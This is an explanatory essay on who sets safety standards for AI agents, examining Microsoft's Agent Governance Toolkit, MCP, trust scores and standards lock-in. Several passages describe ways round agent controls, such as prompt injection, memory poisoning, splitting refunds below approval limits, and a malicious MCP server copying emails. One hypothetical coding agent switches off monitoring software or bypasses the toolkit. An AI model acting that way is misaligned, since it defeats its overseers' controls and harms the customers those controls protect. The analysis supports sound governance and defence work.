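# Who sets safety standards for AI agents when large vendors give away governance tools

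## AI agents, standards and the ways a standard can bind

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applicants, write code and process invoices. Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide what it may do unsupervised and what record of its actions to keep. Legislators have set few rules on these questions, but large technology vendors give away software with such rules built in. If enough companies adopt the same package, its rules could become the working safety standard for agents before any regulator has written one.

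A retailer might put an agent on its customer-service desk. The agent reads a complaint, searches the help pages, looks up the order and pays a refund. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence as typical for such an agent. Looking up the order and paying the refund are tool calls, which are requests by the agent to run an outside function. Before launch, the engineers need to decide whether to log every tool call, above what sum a person should approve a refund, and whether the agent may open other customers' records. A free toolkit has a place to enter each decision. The package in Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, for instance, intercepts each action and checks it against written rules before it runs. Software that permits, blocks, limits or records what agents do while they are running is called governance tooling.

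The retailer gets much less guidance from the law. The EU's AI Act does not define an agent and regulates AI systems mainly by their use. A refund agent normally falls outside the Act's high-risk category, so the retailer's main duty under the Act is to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. Data-protection law governs the personal data in their orders. The Act's requirements on logging and human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as an agent that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date of those requirements for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

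Colorado, the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, replaced that law before it took effect. The new one starts on 1 January 2027 and, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), covers only automated technology that companies use to make "consequential decisions". A refund on a pair of shoes probably would not count as one. Companies that the law covers must keep records, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

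The technical field has not filled the gap by agreeing on standards either. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), tools for monitoring and overseeing running agents are still mostly confined to individual systems, standards for agents' records are only emerging, and providers may never converge on common ones.

### Who issues a standard

People use the word "standard" for documents of very different standing. They usually sort them using a scheme from Brad Biddle, a lawyer who has worked on standards for the chip maker Intel. In *No Standard for Standards*, Biddle (2017) classified standards by the organisation behind them, and he restated the scheme in *Linux Foundation is Eating the World*. A formal standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), has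 some direct or indirect authority from governments. A consortium, such as the groups behind USB and Bluetooth, is a group of companies that cooperate under private rules without any such authority. A single company can also publish a specification, which is a written description of how conforming software must behave, and promote it to everyone else.

Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, applied Biddle's scheme to agents. Their main case is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the specification that Anthropic released in 2024 to connect agents to tools. MCP began as a single-company standard, but in December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a Linux Foundation body that counts as a consortium. The donation moved MCP from one of Biddle's classes to another, and could have done so without any change to the technical text. This is a limit of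 the scheme, which classifies standards by issuer regardless of content. Biddle also concedes that the boundaries between classes blur, since some large consortia look much like formal bodies.

Private standard-setting seems to be normal in the computer industry, and AI agents are not unusual in this respect. In *How Many Standards in a Laptop*, Biddle, White and Woods (2010) identified 251 standards that let a laptop's parts and programs work with other products. Consortia had produced 112 of them, formal bodies 90 and single companies 49. The count was incomplete, and the researchers guessed that the true total was closer to 500.

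A formally endorsed standard can also lose to one that people already use. In the 1980s ISO and a predecessor of the ITU's standards arm developed a full set of networking standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The European Community and IBM endorsed it, but it lost to TCP/IP, the protocols that researchers were already running. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s many of the ISO committees working on OSI were coordinating by email over TCP/IP. TCP/IP had become a de facto standard, one that most of a field follows because others do, without any legal duty. Standards from any of Biddle's three kinds of issuer can become de facto standards, mostly through network effects, the gain to each user as more people join.

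### What a standard covers

Standards also differ in what they demand, which matters more for safety than who issues them. Interoperability standards set how systems connect. MCP, for example, provides a single format for tool calls, where previously each pairing of agent and tool might have needed its own. Process standards set what an organisation must do, such as appoint someone responsible, assess risks, and keep documents and review them. Performance standards set how safe the result must be. For the refund agent, a performance standard might cap the share of payments that go to the wrong person, or require the agent to withstand a fixed set of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read.

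Performance standards for agents are the rarest of the three. Among the drafts that European standards bodies are preparing for the AI Act, the one on accuracy and robustness is the closest to a performance standard, since it covers metrics, test methods and resistance to attack. In early 2026 it was still a confidential working draft.

A company can already obtain a certificate for following a process standard. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should run a management system for its AI. Nannini and colleagues argue that the standard deals with risk to the organisation itself, whereas the AI Act requires control of risk to people outside the organisation. The EU's Joint Research Centre has made the same objection to existing international AI standards in general, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC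 42001 as not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires. A retailer could hold the certificate and follow every procedure in the standard, yet still run an agent that pays refunds to strangers.

Interoperability is even further from safety. Wide adoption of a protocol shows that messages arrive in a form the other side can read. It doesn't show that the actions they request are safe, because a refund to a thief has the same format as a refund to the customer. People easily confuse interoperability with safety because a protocol that tens of thousands of servers support looks proven.

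Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that behaved properly through fifteen versions before its developer added a hidden function that copied users' emails to an outside address. The connection kept working, which allowed the theft to continue. They also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of remote MCP servers that check who is connecting. In 96.6% of the servers tested, the researchers found a flaw in how new client programs register themselves, and some of the flaws let attackers intercept the codes that grant access. That figure covers one mechanism and only servers that check identity, so it does not measure the security of MCP as a whole, but it does show that widespread adoption can coexist with widespread insecurity. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026), a proposal for how companies should structure their agents, describes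 MCP and Agent2Agent, its counterpart for communication between agents, as "useful carriers" that do not by themselves solve authorisation, policy or accountability.

Interoperability still matters for safety. When every tool call has the same format, one checkpoint can inspect them all, although someone has to write the rule it applies. An auditor can also read many companies' records without learning a new layout for each. Bucknall and colleagues therefore argue that agent protocols create an opportunity for attribution, oversight and certification.

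In the laptop study, Biddle and colleagues counted interoperability standards and expressly excluded those for performance, quality and safety. Their evidence that private bodies are good at setting standards therefore applies to interoperability standards, such as those for plugs, file formats and radio links. It does not show whether the same bodies would set an adequate limit on harm.

### Four places to set a standard

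Much of the software at issue is open source, which means its licence gives everyone broad rights to copy, use and change the code. Anyone who dislikes a project's direction may therefore fork it, which means taking a copy and developing it separately. But as Biddle observes, when one party changes code that others share, their systems may stop working together.

Each project has maintainers, who can accept or reject changes. The licence gives outsiders the right to copy the code, but no right to have their changes accepted into the version everyone else uses.

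A foundation is a non-profit that holds a project's assets, such as its trademarks, and sets the rules for running it. It can sign contracts and open a bank account, and it shields the participating companies from liability for one another's acts. The Linux Foundation, the largest host of such projects, had 10 in 2013 and 156 by early 2019. Foundations commonly sell membership in tiers, and members in higher tiers get more influence.

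In practice, standards are set in four places. The most visible is the specification. Whoever edits it decides what counts as correct, and Bucknall and colleagues note that this gives the editors considerable power over everyone downstream, even without formal authority. But a specification cannot enforce its own requirements. The MCP specification, for example, requires that users consent to each use of their data, but it depends on each application's developers to build the consent screen.

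Most developers never work from the text of a standard. They import an implementation, typically the official software kit, and adopt the choices built into it. In April 2026 the security company OX Security disclosed that the official MCP kits passed a launch command from a configuration file to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who could alter the file could run any program. Anthropic replied that MCP's design treats the configuration file as trusted, which leaves safeguards to the developer of the application, and it did not accept that MCP had a vulnerability. Reasonable engineers might side with either company, but the case matters for standard-setting because every server built on the kits inherited the behaviour, and the proposed repair would have broken the way every existing server of that type starts.

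Defaults, the settings that apply when a user changes nothing, are less conspicuous than either. One toolkit might allow every tool call unless a rule forbids it, while another blocks every call unless a rule allows it. If two retailers each install a different one and never change the settings, they will run opposite safety policies, although both could truthfully report that they use governance tooling. Microsoft makes a related point in its launch post: "Optional security tends to go unadopted."

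Finally, a standard can bind through a conformance test, which determines which products may claim to follow a specification. Wi-Fi is the usual example. The engineering body IEEE wrote the technical specification, 802.11. A separate consortium, the Wi-Fi Alliance, invented the name, built the test and licensed the logo, so a manufacturer that wants the logo has to pass the Alliance's test. Biddle thinks it is hard to overstate how important such testing is compared with merely publishing a standard. Wi-Fi also shows that different organisations can control different parts of a standard. A vendor can give away the specification and keep the most popular implementation, or hand the code to a foundation whose test doesn't cover the settings that matter most.

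### What stronger oversight would add

Governance tools are a form of oversight because they let a company monitor and restrain its own agents. Stronger oversight also binds the company, through mandatory incident reports, outside testing, duties that injured people can enforce, and a public authority that can halt a deployment.

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to report incidents to the EU's AI Office. A retailer that builds a refund agent on one of these models does not take on that duty. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on the risks of many interacting agents, argues for wider disclosure. It proposes basing standards for agents on reports of incidents and capability tests, with lighter requirements for small firms.

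The same paper proposes that governments license private auditors and insurers to certify compliance, which is one way to arrange outside testing. Such testing is now voluntary and, judging by public documents, rare. Nannini and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products, in which fewer than a tenth of developers reported any external safety evaluation. Some may have commissioned tests without disclosing them, but unpublished results don't help customers.

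Colorado's new law binds companies, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the law creates no private right of action, so a person wronged by a violation cannot sue under it, and that the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a curable violation before taking action.

Microsoft's toolkit includes a "kill switch" for stopping an agent in an emergency, but the company that runs the agent decides whether to use it. A public power to halt deployments would let an authority order a stop even if the company wanted to continue.

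## What a free agent governance toolkit decides

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April 2026 under the open-source MIT licence, which mainly requires that copies keep the copyright notice. Imran Siddique, an engineering manager at Microsoft, created the toolkit. Microsoft owns the project and hopes to move it to a foundation. By June 2026 the toolkit had reached version 4.1.0. Microsoft's *Agent Governance*, the toolkit's installation page for Python developers, still labels it a public preview, so its interfaces may change.

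At launch the toolkit had seven packages, which a company could install separately. The central package contains the policy engine, which compares a proposed action with written rules and returns a decision. Others give each agent an identity and a trust score, confine it, shut it down, or grade the company's compliance. All the packages contain judgements about what an agent should be free to do, many of which Microsoft's engineers made before any customer installed the software.

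### One refund, step by step

Suppose the retailer's customer-service agent reads a complaint about a broken television and concludes that the customer should get $900 back. The retailer's rules require a person to approve any refund above $500.

The language model inside the agent can only request a refund, by producing a tool call that names the refund function, the order and the amount. Normally the framework, the software library on which the engineers built the agent, would pass that call straight to the payment system. But most frameworks have points where other code can intervene, and the toolkit attaches there. Siddique (2026) demonstrates this in *Governance at the Speed of Agents* with a loan agent and four checks. One keeps the audit trail, one applies the company's rules, one compares the requested tool with a list of allowed tools, and one looks for erratic behaviour. The loan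 agent has a tool for approving small loans, but that tool isn't on the allowed list, so the toolkit blocks the agent's requests to use it.

In the refund case, the policy engine holds the call because $900 is above the limit. A person then approves or refuses it, and the retailer can require several people to agree. Whatever they decide, the toolkit records the attempt, the rules it checked and the result. It links the records cryptographically, so altering one later leaves a trace.

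Although the retailer chose the $500 limit, the toolkit's designers chose what to record. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the log covers what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action worked. If the payment company rejects the transfer, the log will still show an approved refund. A rule that requires approval also doesn't ensure that anyone thinks about the request, because an employee can satisfy it by clicking through two hundred requests an hour without reading the complaints.

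The toolkit's default depends on what has gone wrong. If the policy engine hits an error while checking a rule, it blocks the action. If the engineers never loaded any rules, it allows everything. In an example Microsoft describes, a developer installs the toolkit but forgets the rule files, and the dashboard shows the agent as "governed" even though no rule is in force. For live systems, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that blocks any action without explicit permission, but the customer has to choose it.

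This fits poorly with Microsoft's launch post, which lists "Make security the default, not an add-on" as a lesson from the project. By default, the toolkit intercepts an agent's actions but does not restrict them. That choice can be defended on practical grounds, since a package that blocked everything on installation would break most agents on their first run, and many developers would probably remove it. A regulator might still have chosen a more restrictive default.

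The people responsible for a rule may also be unable to change it themselves. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside review, points out that changing a policy means editing a configuration file, running tests and deploying the result. The retailer's lawyers might decide that $500 is too high and then have to wait for an engineer to lower it.

### Identity and the trust score

Each agent gets an identifier and a cryptographic key for signing messages to other agents. A valid signature proves which agent sent a message, but not that the agent is doing what its owner wanted. The toolkit also encourages companies to name a sponsor for each agent, a person who vouches for it, and gives agents without one a lower starting score. This is a sensible judgement about responsibility, although naming a sponsor doesn't ensure that the sponsor monitors the agent.

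The toolkit's handling of identity also leaves a gap in access control, because the toolkit does not track which credentials an agent holds. An agent that receives a password or access token for one task may keep it during the next. An attacker who takes over the agent during the second task would then get that access too.

The trust score runs from 0 to 1000. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* gives the formula:

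trust score = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × task success + 0.25 × behaviour + 0.15 × identity

Each component also runs from 0 to 1000. The compliance score measures how often the agent's actions follow the rules, and the task success score measures how often it finishes its work without errors. The behaviour score falls when the software detects something unusual, such as a burst of activity or the use of an unexpected tool. The identity score depends on valid credentials, registration and a verified sponsor.

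The guide lists a penalty for each kind of lapse. Multiplying each penalty by its component's weight gives the reduction in the total score.

| Lapse | Penalty on the component | Weight | Points off the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule | 50 | 0.35 | 17.5 |
| Failing a task | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Expired credentials | 200 | 0.15 | 30 |
| Unusual behaviour | 200 | 0.25 | 50 |

By these numbers, an agent loses less trust for breaking a rule than for failing at its job or letting its credentials expire. Failures on live tasks count three times as much as others, which widens the gap. Microsoft may have chosen this ranking because a forbidden action does no damage when the engine blocks it, while a failed task may leave a customer without help. But the ranking is strange for a measure of safety, and a company that looks only at the final score will not notice it. After a violation, the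 score recovers by 10 points a day if the agent behaves, so the penalty for a single broken rule disappears within two days.

The guide's worked example doesn't follow the formula exactly either. Its sample agent has component scores of 900, 700, 650 and 800, which give 772.5 under the formula, but the guide lists a total of 750. The guide also lowers the scores of idle agents and limits how fast any score can rise, and one of those adjustments might explain the difference.

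Software calculates each agent's score, and agents cannot edit their own, but people chose the starting scores. A registered agent starts at 600 with a verified sponsor and at 450 without a sponsor. An agent that the company discovers running unregistered starts at 200. An agent that another agent creates gets 70% of its parent's score.

The company then decides what each score permits. Microsoft suggests three sets of thresholds. In the strictest, meant for regulated industries, an agent needs a score of 600 to write data and 700 to send email. In the loosest, meant for internal tools and experiments, it needs 300 and 400. A new agent with a sponsor can therefore write data before it has any track record, even under the strictest set. A retailer can pick other numbers, but the guide contains no data on whether agents that score 800 do less harm than agents that score 500.

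The refund agent shows why such data would matter. Suppose thieves learn to write convincing complaints and the agent pays them promptly, always below the $500 limit. Its score would rise towards 1000, because it has finished its tasks, followed every rule and done nothing unusual.

### Rings, the kill switch and the compliance grade

Computer processors give the core of an operating system more privileges than ordinary programs, and engineers call these privilege levels rings. The toolkit borrows this idea, and an online reference guide, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, lists four rings: ring 0 for the governance software itself, ring 1 for software that coordinates agents, ring 2 for ordinary agents and ring 3 for code from outside the company. Developers can also tie an agent's ring to its trust score.

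Under this scheme, a company's own hastily written agent would start with more freedom than a supplier's carefully tested one, because the supplier's agent counts as an outsider. That may suit the company, which can at least inspect its own code, but the scheme sorts agents by origin rather than safety.

Unlike a processor, which enforces its rings in hardware, the toolkit runs as ordinary software in the same process as the agent. Microsoft does not offer it as a substitute for operating-system isolation, and the project's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers, which isolate programs from one another.

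Either a person or the software can trigger the kill switch. The toolkit immediately suspends any agent whose behaviour is unusual enough for quarantine, and a company can set it to suspend all of the company's agents when spending passes a limit. After a quarantine, someone has to reinstate the agent by hand, and its score restarts at 300.

Whoever sets the trigger for stopping an agent has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each real problem caught. At a retailer, a burst of refunds might be fraud or ordinary returns after Christmas. A needless stop costs the retailer money, while a missed one may harm customers. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause problems. The toolkit tries to reverse the steps already taken, but *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* warns that a reversal can leave outside systems partly changed. A customer could end up with a cancelled order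 and no refund.

The compliance package links the toolkit's features to legal requirements and standards. The documentation menu on Microsoft's *Changelog* page includes a checklist for the EU's AI Act and mappings to ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2, a scheme for auditing how service companies protect data. The package can also give an installation a grade from A to F, a percentage for "coverage" and a badge to display.

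Microsoft decided which controls count toward the toolkit's grade and how many of them earn an A. Those decisions have no legal force. Siddique's post ends with a disclaimer that the toolkit does not guarantee compliance with any regulatory framework, including the AI Act. Microsoft also lists "Turnkey compliance solution" among the things the toolkit is not. A manager who sees an A on a dashboard may never read either page.

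### Ten risks from OWASP

Microsoft took its list of dangers from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose lists of common security flaws many developers use as checklists. OWASP published this list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. The ten risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity abuse, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

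Microsoft then matched each risk to a feature of the toolkit. It matched tool misuse to limits on which tools an agent may use, and cascading failures to circuit breakers, which cut off a failing component before it causes others to fail. On that basis, Microsoft called the toolkit the first to "address" all ten risks.

The claim establishes that Microsoft has at least one relevant feature for every item on the list. That is useful because a developer starting from nothing could easily forget half the items. It does not establish that each feature works or covers most of the risk it is matched to.

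Goal hijacking is the clearest example. An attacker typically hijacks an agent through prompt injection. In its launch post, Microsoft offers a classifier that judges the intent behind an action as the defense, but it states on its limitations page that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. Both statements can be true, because the toolkit can block a forbidden action without detecting the hijacking that led to it. But if the attacker wants something the rules permit, such as a $450 refund, the toolkit has no basis for blocking it.

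Microsoft's defense against memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false information for the agent to use later, has a similar gap. It takes a majority vote among the answers of several models, but the toolkit does not check the origin or freshness of the documents an agent retrieves. If several models read the same forged returns policy, they might well agree on the same wrong answer.

OWASP is a security organisation, and its ten risks mostly involve attackers, compromised components and agents out of control. An agent could wrongly turn down honest customers or screen out older job applicants without exhibiting any of these risks. A company that defines agent safety by OWASP's list therefore adopts the security profession's idea of harm, probably without discussing it.

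### Speed, tests and evidence of fewer harms

Microsoft reports that the toolkit's policy engine makes at least 99% of its decisions in under 0.1 milliseconds. It says this figure covers only rule evaluation, which accounts for the whole delay when a single agent runs in a single process. When agents communicate across a network, signatures, trust checks and transmission raise the delay to between 5 and 50 milliseconds per interaction.

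Speed has some bearing on safety because it affects whether people leave the checks switched on, but it doesn't make the rules the engine applies any better.

The test counts have a similar limit. At launch the toolkit had more than 9,500 tests, and *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* gives a later total of more than 13,000, of which 992 check conformance with the project's ten specifications. Passing them is evidence that the code does what its developers intended. The guide also cites benchmarks in which 0.00% of policy violations got through. A policy violation is an action that a rule forbids, so the figure excludes harmful actions that no rule forbids, such as the thieves' refunds.

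Someone could test whether the toolkit reduces harm by comparing losses or incidents among similar agents with and without it, or by inviting outsiders to attack it. According to Rubinlake, a group of outside testers examined the code and published 15 ways around the toolkit's controls, although they judged the architecture sound on paper. Rubinlake advises companies to assume that the findings apply to their own installation until they have checked the version they use.

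There is less evidence of real use. Microsoft reports 9,400 copies of the code, 3,000 page views and 1,278 unique developers over two weeks. There were three times as many copies as views, which suggests that automated build systems made many of them. Rubinlake counted about 6,180 stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects they like, but had no production deployments to cite. It also found that one maintainer had contributed most of the work. Stars and copies show interest but not continued use, since a developer who tries the software for an afternoon can add to both.

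IBM is the closest thing to a named user. In Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026), an executive at IBM's consulting arm says that IBM has built secure and compliant agents for clients through its experience with a newer part of the toolkit. This endorsement, made in a product announcement, includes no count of agents and no before-and-after comparison.

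### When every step is allowed

The thieves' best method may be to split a refund into two requests. The retailer's agent needs approval for a $900 refund, but the rule allows it to refund $450 on Monday and another $450 on Tuesday for the same television without approval.

Microsoft acknowledges the general problem and gives a worse example. If a company lets its agent read the customer database and post to Slack, the workplace chat service, the agent can copy the customer list into a public channel. The toolkit will allow both steps because it does not connect them. This is partly because the policy engine is stateless, which means that it keeps no memory of earlier decisions, so it treats the second refund like the first. Microsoft's engineers chose a stateless engine because it is easier to run on many machines at once and easier to audit.

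Companies have some ways around this. They can cap the number of tool calls an agent makes, or block messages that contain patterns such as card numbers. Siddique also describes limits on the combined activity of several agents. In his example, three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls in a minute, and the toolkit slows them down because they have exceeded a shared limit of 100. An engineer could probably use the same mechanism to cap the total refunded to one customer in a month. But the engineer would have to foresee that this total was worth watching, and frauds usually succeed because nobody anticipated them.

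A more ambitious remedy is to check the agent's actions against an approved plan. The agent lists the actions it intends to take, a person or a program approves the list, and the toolkit compares each action with it. If the agent departs from the plan, the company can choose to refuse the action, only log it, or apply what the toolkit calls a soft block. That name is misleading, because a soft block lets the action go ahead, lowers the agent's trust score and sends someone an alert. Siddique's sample code selects this option for an agent that can transfer funds, so the alert may arrive after the transfer has gone through.

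Even a strict version would catch only departures from the plan. If the plan is to look up an order and then refund the customer, it would miss a refund to a thief, because the agent followed the plan. Catching that mistake requires comparing the outcome with what the retailer wanted. Microsoft said on its limitations page that it was building checks of this kind, which would run after an action and examine its effect.

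A harder case for the toolkit is an agent that interferes with the controls themselves. For example, a coding agent asked to speed up a slow system might decide to switch off the monitoring software because it uses processing power. The toolkit blocks the agent's tool call if a rule forbids it, but lets the call through if the company has given the agent broad administrative rights, as companies often do for such work. If the agent finds a route that bypasses the toolkit, the toolkit can't intercept it. Microsoft leaves such escape attempts to containers, network restrictions and access controls, which the company using the agent has to set up separately. The toolkit also does nothing about agents that run without it, and in a large company those may be the ones that most need attention.

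### One standard or several

Microsoft wants at least part of its toolkit to become the common standard. On 2 June 2026 it announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which defines five points at which software can check an agent: its input, language model, stored state, tool use and output. Developers write the controls in a configuration file that should work with any framework. Microsoft called ACS an "open industry specification" and compared it with MCP. It named eleven customers and partners that endorsed ACS, including KPMG, IBM and CrewAI.

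Six days earlier, another group had launched the Agent Control Standard, also abbreviated ACS. Its co-creator Michael Bargury is chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. BriefGlance's *New Open Standard Aims to Tame Autonomous AI Agents for Enterprise Use* (2026) describes three layers of the standard. The first adds checks at moments such as when an agent calls a tool or stores a memory, and a "Guardian Agent" can then allow, deny or modify the action. The second extends existing record formats, and the third provides an inventory of each agent's components.

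Both projects put checks outside the model, at similar points in the agent's work, and both have open-source code. Each is presented as belonging to the whole industry, although a single vendor's staff play a leading part in it. Because both are called ACS, a developer who reads that a product "supports ACS" will need to ask which one it supports.

Neither settles what the checks should conclude. Microsoft describes the controls in its specification as deterministic, which normally means that the same input always gives the same result. But the specification allows a control to be a second language model that judges the first, so the check runs at the same point every time but its result may vary. Two companies could both follow the specification while one stops every refund above $500 and the other has a model judge whether the refund seems reasonable.

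Microsoft is also building a paid service on similar ideas. In November, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) presented a managed policy engine for Foundry, Microsoft's commercial platform for agents. A dashboard shows administrators which policies apply across their company's agents and which agents violate them. This addresses a weakness of the free toolkit, which relies on each team to install the software and load the rules correctly.

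A company that changed toolkits could keep some of its work. Microsoft's policy engine accepts rules in Cedar, a language that Amazon created, and in Rego, which comes from the independent Open Policy Agent project. A retailer that wrote its $500 limit in either could probably take the rule to another engine that reads the same language. The toolkit also stores rules, logs and keys in ordinary formats, and its core packages run without Microsoft's cloud. The trust thresholds would be harder to move, because a rule that an agent needs 700 points to send email can't be applied without the formula that produces the points.

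## Why a free tool becomes hard to avoid

A retailer that wrote its refund rules in Cedar or Rego could leave Microsoft's toolkit fairly easily in the first month. After two years, leaving might be expensive, even though the licence would still allow it at any time. Economists have studied this pattern since the 1980s, mostly in products such as telephones, typewriters and video recorders.

### From a free download to an installed base

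An engineer can install a free package in an afternoon, while a paid one usually needs a budget and a contract. The engineer may therefore have a free tool running before anyone senior has compared it with the alternatives. Rivals also have little room to compete on price, because the maker of a safer tool can match a price of zero but can go lower only by paying its customers. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that where people gain from using compatible products, even a temporary price cut can permanently keep a competitor out.

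Integration with popular frameworks also makes the free tool convenient. Microsoft names five products that have made agents easy to build, including LangChain, CrewAI and two Microsoft-branded products. If a toolkit already connects to the retailer's framework, the retailer's engineers don't have to write the connection themselves. A competitor has to build a connector for each framework and update it whenever the framework changes.

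Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, described three network effects, or ways in which other users can make a product more valuable. A telephone is worth more when there are more people to call. A popular computer attracts more software. A common car is easier to get repaired, and foreign carmakers at first sold poorly because buyers knew their service networks were thin.

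Like the telephone, MCP becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because an agent that supports it can reach every tool that supports it. A governance toolkit mostly works without other users. The retailer's $500 refund limit, for example, works just as well if no other company has installed the same software. Adoption by other companies matters more when their agents need to check one another's identity. The toolkit's network effects are probably weaker than MCP's and come mainly from ready-made rules, connectors and people who know how to use it.

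The people trained to use a tool may do the most to make it hard to avoid. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the dominance of the standard keyboard to the training of typists. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival layouts soon appeared. Teachers of the new method of touch typing then adapted it to the QWERTY keyboard on Remington's machines. Offices bought the layout that most typists knew, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

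Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival typewriters began to offer QWERTY as an option. They could change a keyboard more easily than typists could change their habits. Something similar could happen with auditors of AI agents. An auditor who has examined many installations of one toolkit knows where to look in the next, and will probably take longer and charge more to examine an unfamiliar toolkit. Vendors of competing toolkits would then have a reason to copy the familiar format, including any gaps in what it records.

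A company that wants to leave also has to rewrite its rules, repeat its tests and retrain its staff. Farrell and Saloner's 1986 paper adds that when users move gradually, the earliest movers lose disproportionately, because they give up compatibility with everyone who has stayed. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others. Microsoft's toolkit has not reached this stage. Rubinlake advises its users to fix the exact version they run and to budget for migration even between minor releases, so leaving may not be much more disruptive than staying.

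### A small model of lock-in

Simple arithmetic can show how these pressures might keep a worse tool in place. Suppose that a tool's value to a company is its own quality plus a benefit that grows with the share of companies using it:

value = quality + 6 × share of users

Tool A has a quality of 3. Tool B is safer and has a quality of 5. Every company uses one or the other, and each newcomer picks whichever is worth more at the time.

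| Share of users on A | Value of A | Value of B | Newcomers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 11 | B |
| 50% | 6 | 8 | B |
| 66.7% | 7 | 7 | Either |
| 80% | 7.8 | 6.2 | A |
| 100% | 9 | 5 | A |

Once A holds more than two-thirds of the users, every newcomer chooses A and its share keeps growing. Each choice is sensible for the company that makes it, but if everyone uses A, each company gets 9 instead of the 11 it would get if everyone used B.

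When A has 80% of users, B needs a bonus of 1.6 to match it. B's maker can't provide that by undercutting A, which is already free, but it could offer cloud credits, or an insurer could give B's users a discount. Compatibility would also work if B's users could benefit from one-third of A's users, for example by reading their rules and records. B would then gain 6 × 0.8 × 1/3 = 1.6. This assumes that A's users gain nothing in return. If they benefited from the same fraction of B's users, that fraction would have to be four-ninths.

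A's maker may not want to help. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would make people better off overall, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. Microsoft's policy engine accepts rules in languages that Microsoft does not control, as their theory would predict for a newcomer. How Microsoft behaves if it wins most of the market would be a better test. But a rival can sometimes make its product compatible without the leader's help. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) includes converters among the ways to make products work together, and an open file format makes a converter easier to write.

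The table doesn't explain how the worse tool gets its lead, since newcomers would choose B from an even split. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) offers one explanation. In its model, some adopters naturally prefer one technology and some the other, and they arrive in random order. An early run of adopters who prefer the same technology can give it a lead that grows until every newcomer picks it regardless of preference. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes or subsidies may not easily reverse the result.

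Expectations can also create the lead. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers act on the network size they expect. If companies expect A to end up with 90% of users, they value A at 8.4 and B at 5.6, and will choose A before it has any users. A large vendor can therefore gain an advantage just by announcing a tool with well-known partners.

### What the model leaves out

The result depends heavily on the invented weight of 6 for the share of users. If that weight were below 2, newcomers would choose B even when everyone else was on A. MCP's network effects could well be strong enough for lock-in, but a governance toolkit's may not be, in which case a better toolkit could win on quality alone.

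The benefit also rises by the same amount with each additional user. Katz and Shapiro assumed that each user adds less than the one before, which seems more realistic for a toolkit. A company may gain a lot from the first thousand users who write rules and report faults, and very little from the next hundred thousand.

The model also assumes that each company runs only one tool and that quality is fixed. If B is open source, A's maintainers can copy its best safety features, subject to the licence, and A's users would get safer software without switching. Improving A might then do more good than campaigning for B, provided A's maintainers accept the changes. The model also leaves out switching costs because it describes only newcomers. A company already using A would need a larger bonus to move.

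For safety, though, the model's most serious omission is the effect on people who don't choose the tool, such as a customer whose data leaks or a job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects. The model includes only the tool's value to the company that installs it. If B prevents harm to these other people but slows the company's agents, the company might rate B below A even without network effects. Companies could then settle on the less safe tool even if they judge their own interests correctly.

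### How often do people really get stuck?

The model doesn't account for companies talking to one another. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that firms with identical preferences and complete information don't get trapped in an inferior standard, but that firms can when each is unsure what the others want.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis went further and challenged the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gains from the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis examined typing experiments, ergonomic studies and early competition between keyboards, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. If they are right, David's history still explains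 how an industry settled on one design, but it doesn't show that the design was a bad one.

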